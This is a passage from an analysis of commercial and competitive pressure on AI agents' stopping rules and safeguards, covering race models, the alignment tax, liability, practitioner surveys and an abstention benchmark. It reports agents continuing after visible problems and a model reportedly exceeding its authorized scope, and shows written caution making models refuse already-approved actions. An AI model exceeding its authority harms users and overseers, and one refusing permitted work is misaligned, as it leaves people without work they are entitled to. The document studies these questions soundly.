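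Developers still want agents to stop sometimes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. They also seem to pay attention at such moments. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan lets the user settle the main questions before the work begins, when a correction takes little effort. Reviewing a plan won't catch a problem that appears halfway through, and in AgentAbstain the agents often carried on after such a problem was visible.

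## Pressure from users, rivals and investors to remove the safeguard

Developers say they want coding agents to check in before risky changes, but the companies that sell these agents compete partly on how much work an agent finishes alone. If abstaining makes a system less useful and rivals sell systems that don't abstain, the cautious company will either lose customers or drop the safeguard, and either way most people will end up using systems without it.

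This argument assumes that buyers gain more from the extra work than they lose from the extra mistakes. A well-informed buyer can compare the two, as in Chow's rule. If a declined task is worth nothing, a correctly completed one is worth $100, and the chance of error is 5%, the buyer does better with the system that doesn't abstain as long as an error costs less than $1,900.

A safeguard that declined only tasks where an error would do serious damage should attract informed buyers. One that declines every unfamiliar task also refuses tasks where an error would do little damage, so it is more vulnerable to competition.

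### The alignment tax

Paul Christiano, who had discussed the burrito problem with Yudkowsky in 2016, argued in 2017 that research on safe AI should aim for methods that can compete with unsafe ones. He pointed out that a developer can easily avoid unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much the developer gives up. Ideally, a safe system would be as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build, safe or not.

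More exactly, he wanted the share of resources that goes to safety to fall toward zero as systems become more powerful. Suppose a mentor spends 100 hours supervising a system that does 1,000 hours of work. If the next system does 100,000 hours of work, the mentor may spend more than 100 hours supervising it, but must spend well under 10,000 hours.

Declining unfamiliar tasks probably fails this test. A more powerful system can take on more tasks that nobody has done before, so the rule is likely to waste a growing share of what the system could do. Deferring when a situation is ambiguous could pass if the list of hypotheses is restricted enough, because the number of questions then levels off while the amount of work keeps growing.

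Christiano set the standard so high for two reasons. Researchers can usually tell whether a method is roughly competitive, but if it isn't, they struggle to tell how far it falls short. And a developer can't safely adopt a less efficient method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the most risk. He did expect society to be willing to give up some efficiency for safety, but he thought a larger loss would make the necessary coordination harder.

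People often call this loss the alignment tax. *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the EA Forum discussion site, defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. It credits Christiano with distinguishing ways to pay the tax, such as helping developers coordinate, from ways to reduce it. A law requiring every company to use the same stopping rule would help them pay the tax. Having AI systems ask about ambiguous cases, instead of declining every unfamiliar one, would reduce it.

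### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety makes a team slower, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

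A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1, and doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point, which is worth about 0.01. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and the same is true for the other team.

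Both teams keep cutting *s* until it reaches 0.5. Winning is then worth only half as much, so a further cut of 0.01 would gain a team 0.005 and lose it the same amount. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all wins end in disaster, so the race has lowered each team's expected value from 0.5 to 0.25.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 1. To win, the other team would have to set its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.3, the other team can't win even with no safety at all. If the leader chose anything higher, the other team would undercut it. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and wins with a 70% risk of disaster.

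The alignment tax enters the model through *µ*. When *µ* is 1, going from no safety to full safety costs as much speed as the whole range of capability. If full safety costs only a tenth of that range, the results are the same as for *µ* = 10. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Cost of full safety, as a share of the capability range | No team's capability known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
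|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The model supports Christiano's emphasis on making safety require little sacrifice. Reducing that sacrifice from 100% to 10% of the range lowers the risk from 67% to 10%, even between hostile teams that know everything about each other. Less obviously, the risk in the model is lowest when nobody knows who is ahead. Additional teams usually raise the risk. With five hostile teams, unknown capabilities and the full sacrifice for safety, it rises from 50% to 80%.

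### Changing the rules of the race

Much of the danger in this model comes from its assumption that only one team wins. In practice, several companies sell coding agents at the same time, and a customer can leave after a bad experience. The model also treats safety purely as a loss of speed, although some customers might pay for it. The teams race only once and cannot make agreements.

If companies raced repeatedly, for instance with each new generation of models, an agreement might last. In the first case, with two hostile teams and unknown capabilities, a team that secretly breaks an agreement to be fully safe can raise its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.54. If the agreement then collapses, each team's expected value in the next round falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the cheater loses more in that one round than five times what it gained by cheating. This gives companies a good reason to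 cooperate, provided they can detect cheating and no disaster ends the series first.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also argue that companies need not be stuck in such a race. They list trust, shared gains and shared losses among the conditions that favor cooperation. In the race model, teams already share the losses, because a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Sharing the gains has the same effect as reducing enmity. If each team received half the value of the other's success, *e* would fall to 0.5, and two teams with unknown capabilities would both choose full safety.

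The original model has no liability, but we can add it by making a team that causes a disaster pay a penalty *D*, on a scale where a successful project is worth 1. In the first case, each team's safety then becomes 1/2 + *D*/(1 + *D*), up to a maximum of 1. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to about 17%, and a penalty of 1 removes it.

But a court can't collect more than a company owns, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. If the company is worth half as much as the success it hopes for, the largest penalty it can pay is 0.5, and the 17% risk remains. So its investors may favor more risk than the public would accept.

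Even without a race, a developer can profit from releasing a system that harms society overall, because outsiders bear much of the harm. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose each completed task is worth $100, and an error costs the developer $500 but costs everyone together $5,000. The developer gains from releasing the system if the error rate is below about 17%, while society gains only if it is below about 2%. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% would lead the developer to release the system, and society would lose an average of $155 per task, net of the benefits.

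A stopping rule that catches only some dangerous cases could have this effect. A better rule or more liability for the developer may fix the problem, but the example shows why a company's readiness to sell a system isn't good evidence that the system is safe enough.

### What engineers say about efficiency and safety

There is some direct evidence that people who build agents feel this pressure. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations between February and May 2026 and then surveyed 80 others. All of them build agents for software engineering, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies.

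Some interviewees described teams that recognized the risks but were reluctant to add safeguards that might limit performance. One said, "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed." Another knew that AI-written code in a project might eventually fail badly but felt there was no choice except to keep going. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many teams behaved this way.

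In the same study's survey, 83.5% of respondents rated it effective for an agent to pause and ask a person when it doesn't know something, instead of guessing. Only one of the 12 practices surveyed scored higher, by 0.3 percentage points. And 80.8% approved of enforcing the most important limits outside the written instructions, for example by intercepting an agent's commands or requiring a person's permission. But people may not use a practice they consider effective, particularly when they have a deadline.

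A safeguard can also disappear without anyone deciding that safety matters less. Interviewees said that rules they had built around a weak model's limitations became a hindrance when a stronger model replaced it. A rule that makes an agent stop at anything unfamiliar could easily look like one of these outdated rules. Updates from the model's supplier can also change an agent's behavior, so it might start asking less often without its builders noticing.

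*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that companies undervalue stopping partly because they commonly judge an agent by how many tasks it completes and how few exchanges it needs. An agent that asks questions looks worse on both measures, even when the questions are necessary. The delay from asking is visible immediately, but the harm from an unauthorized action may appear much later, and people may blame it on something else.

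Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. One completes them all but damages a customer's records in two. The other completes 95 and stops to ask about the remaining five, including those two. Until somebody discovers the damage, the company will record success rates of 100% for the first agent and 95% for the second. A manager who cares about safety could therefore still prefer the worse agent. Training that rewards only results adds to the problem, as does experienced users' habit of approving actions automatically.

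### How users respond to an adviser that abstains

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment to test whether users resent a system that sometimes declines to help or take it more seriously when it does help. They recruited 600 people online and analyzed the results of the 455 who passed their checks.

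Each participant made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. They answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. In one group, the AI gave advice every time. In the other, the researchers told participants that the AI would give advice only when it judged that this would help, and it withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation.

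| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| The other 340 | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The two groups' reactions differed by a statistically significant amount, although the drop among the 340 was small enough to be chance. The self-rated experts made up about a quarter of the sample, so the gain and the loss almost cancel, and on average abstention made people neither more nor less willing to take advice.

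Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often the self-rated experts accepted advice when their own first answer was wrong. Those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later. With abstention, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. The experts in the abstention group also reported less mental effort, 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. Wolczynski and colleagues think that having fewer recommendations to evaluate left people more willing to consider the rest, but they estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

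Scientists and engineers probably rate their own expertise highly, so the result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to sell them a system that abstains. But the researchers chose at random which decisions the AI would skip, so its abstentions were unrelated to how unfamiliar a case was. They also made its advice always sound, so abstaining never protected anyone from bad advice. Most importantly for the argument about competition, participants couldn't switch to a rival product that always answered, and people might buy that rival even if they accept more of a cautious system's recommendations.

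### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

Leading AI companies have recently loosened their safeguards, but they have also given up business for safety. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race between teams that know each other's capabilities, where the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

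In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI held back a product while its rivals kept selling theirs, which is evidence against the claim that competition always forces companies to remove safeguards. The decision may also have been good business, because a model that exceeds its authority could harm paying customers.

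Neither case involved a safeguard that makes AI systems decline unfamiliar tasks. Anthropic changed a promise about when it would stop developing models, and OpenAI withheld a particular model. Postponing a release costs a company some months of sales, but a rule against unfamiliar tasks would limit every product while it was in force. A company that accepts the delay might still refuse the rule.

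### The case that stopping makes agents more useful

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that a safer agent need not be less useful. They propose "informed abstention", in which an agent pauses because something specific is missing and takes a definite step to obtain it. If a user asks for a bonus for Sarah and the company has two employees with that name, the agent asks which one. If it can't tell whether a server has restarted, it checks the server's status. If an action would commit the company to something, it asks for explicit approval.

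The test used 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 unsafe tasks, the agent lacked necessary information or approval and should have stopped, while in the 24 safe tasks it had everything it needed. Each of seven models worked without a policy, then with written advice to be careful, and finally with a separate program that checked each action before it took effect. In each cell, the first figure is the share of unsafe tasks where the agent stopped, and the second is the share of safe tasks it completed without unnecessary questions.

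| Model | No policy | Written advice | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68%, 71% | 78%, 79% | 90%, 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69%, 25% | 76%, 4% | 91%, 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74%, 54% | 78%, 67% | 88%, 83% |

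With the separate check, all seven models stopped more often when they should have, and six also completed more of the safe tasks than they had without any policy. Only Llama 3.1 8B became less useful. The written advice made GPT-4o and the two Claude models stop at almost everything, including actions the user had already approved. A company that tried only written advice might well conclude that caution ruins a product.

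The experiment had only 24 safe tasks, so each one changes the result by about 4 percentage points. The models with the separate check were also told not to ask again once the user had approved something. That instruction alone may account for much of the recovery, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the check. As in the other agent benchmarks, the user can usually supply what is missing. The results are therefore evidence that precise stopping rules can sell, but they provide little evidence about a rule that declines whatever is new.

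### When caution sells

Customers have the strongest reason to pay for caution when an error would be irreversible and they would bear the loss. A hospital that could face a lawsuit over a wrong dose may prefer a system that asks a doctor, while a student who wants ideas for an essay probably won't. Making developers liable shifts more of the loss to them, and because they choose the stopping rule, this narrows the dangerous valley.

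Insurance could turn the risk of a rare disaster into a regular price that buyers can compare. Suppose a company would lose $10 million if an agent destroyed its database, and that each year an ordinary agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so and a cautious agent a 1 in 10,000 chance. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would charge $10,000 a year for the ordinary agent and $1,000 for the cautious one. The cautious agent would be cheaper as long as its pauses cost the company less than $9,000 a year.

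Regulated buyers may also need to show an auditor why an agent acted. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a record of what was missing at each pause and what happened next, which would help buyers do this. The record would also help a company see the benefit of stopping, which ordinary measures of success leave out. One regulated organization in the study by Lyu and colleagues already pairs each agent with a second agent that tracks, among other things, how many defects the first one prevents.

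Even a regulator that cares about safety may press a company to make its system stop less, as city officials' complaints about stalled cars after the San Francisco blackout suggest.

Insurance works best when insurers have many past failures to count. They can learn how often AI agents delete databases, but they have no comparable record for a kind of material that nobody has made. They might refuse to cover the first trials or charge as if the worst outcome were likely. A laboratory could lower the premium by using a system that asks before it acts, but only if somebody could answer its questions.
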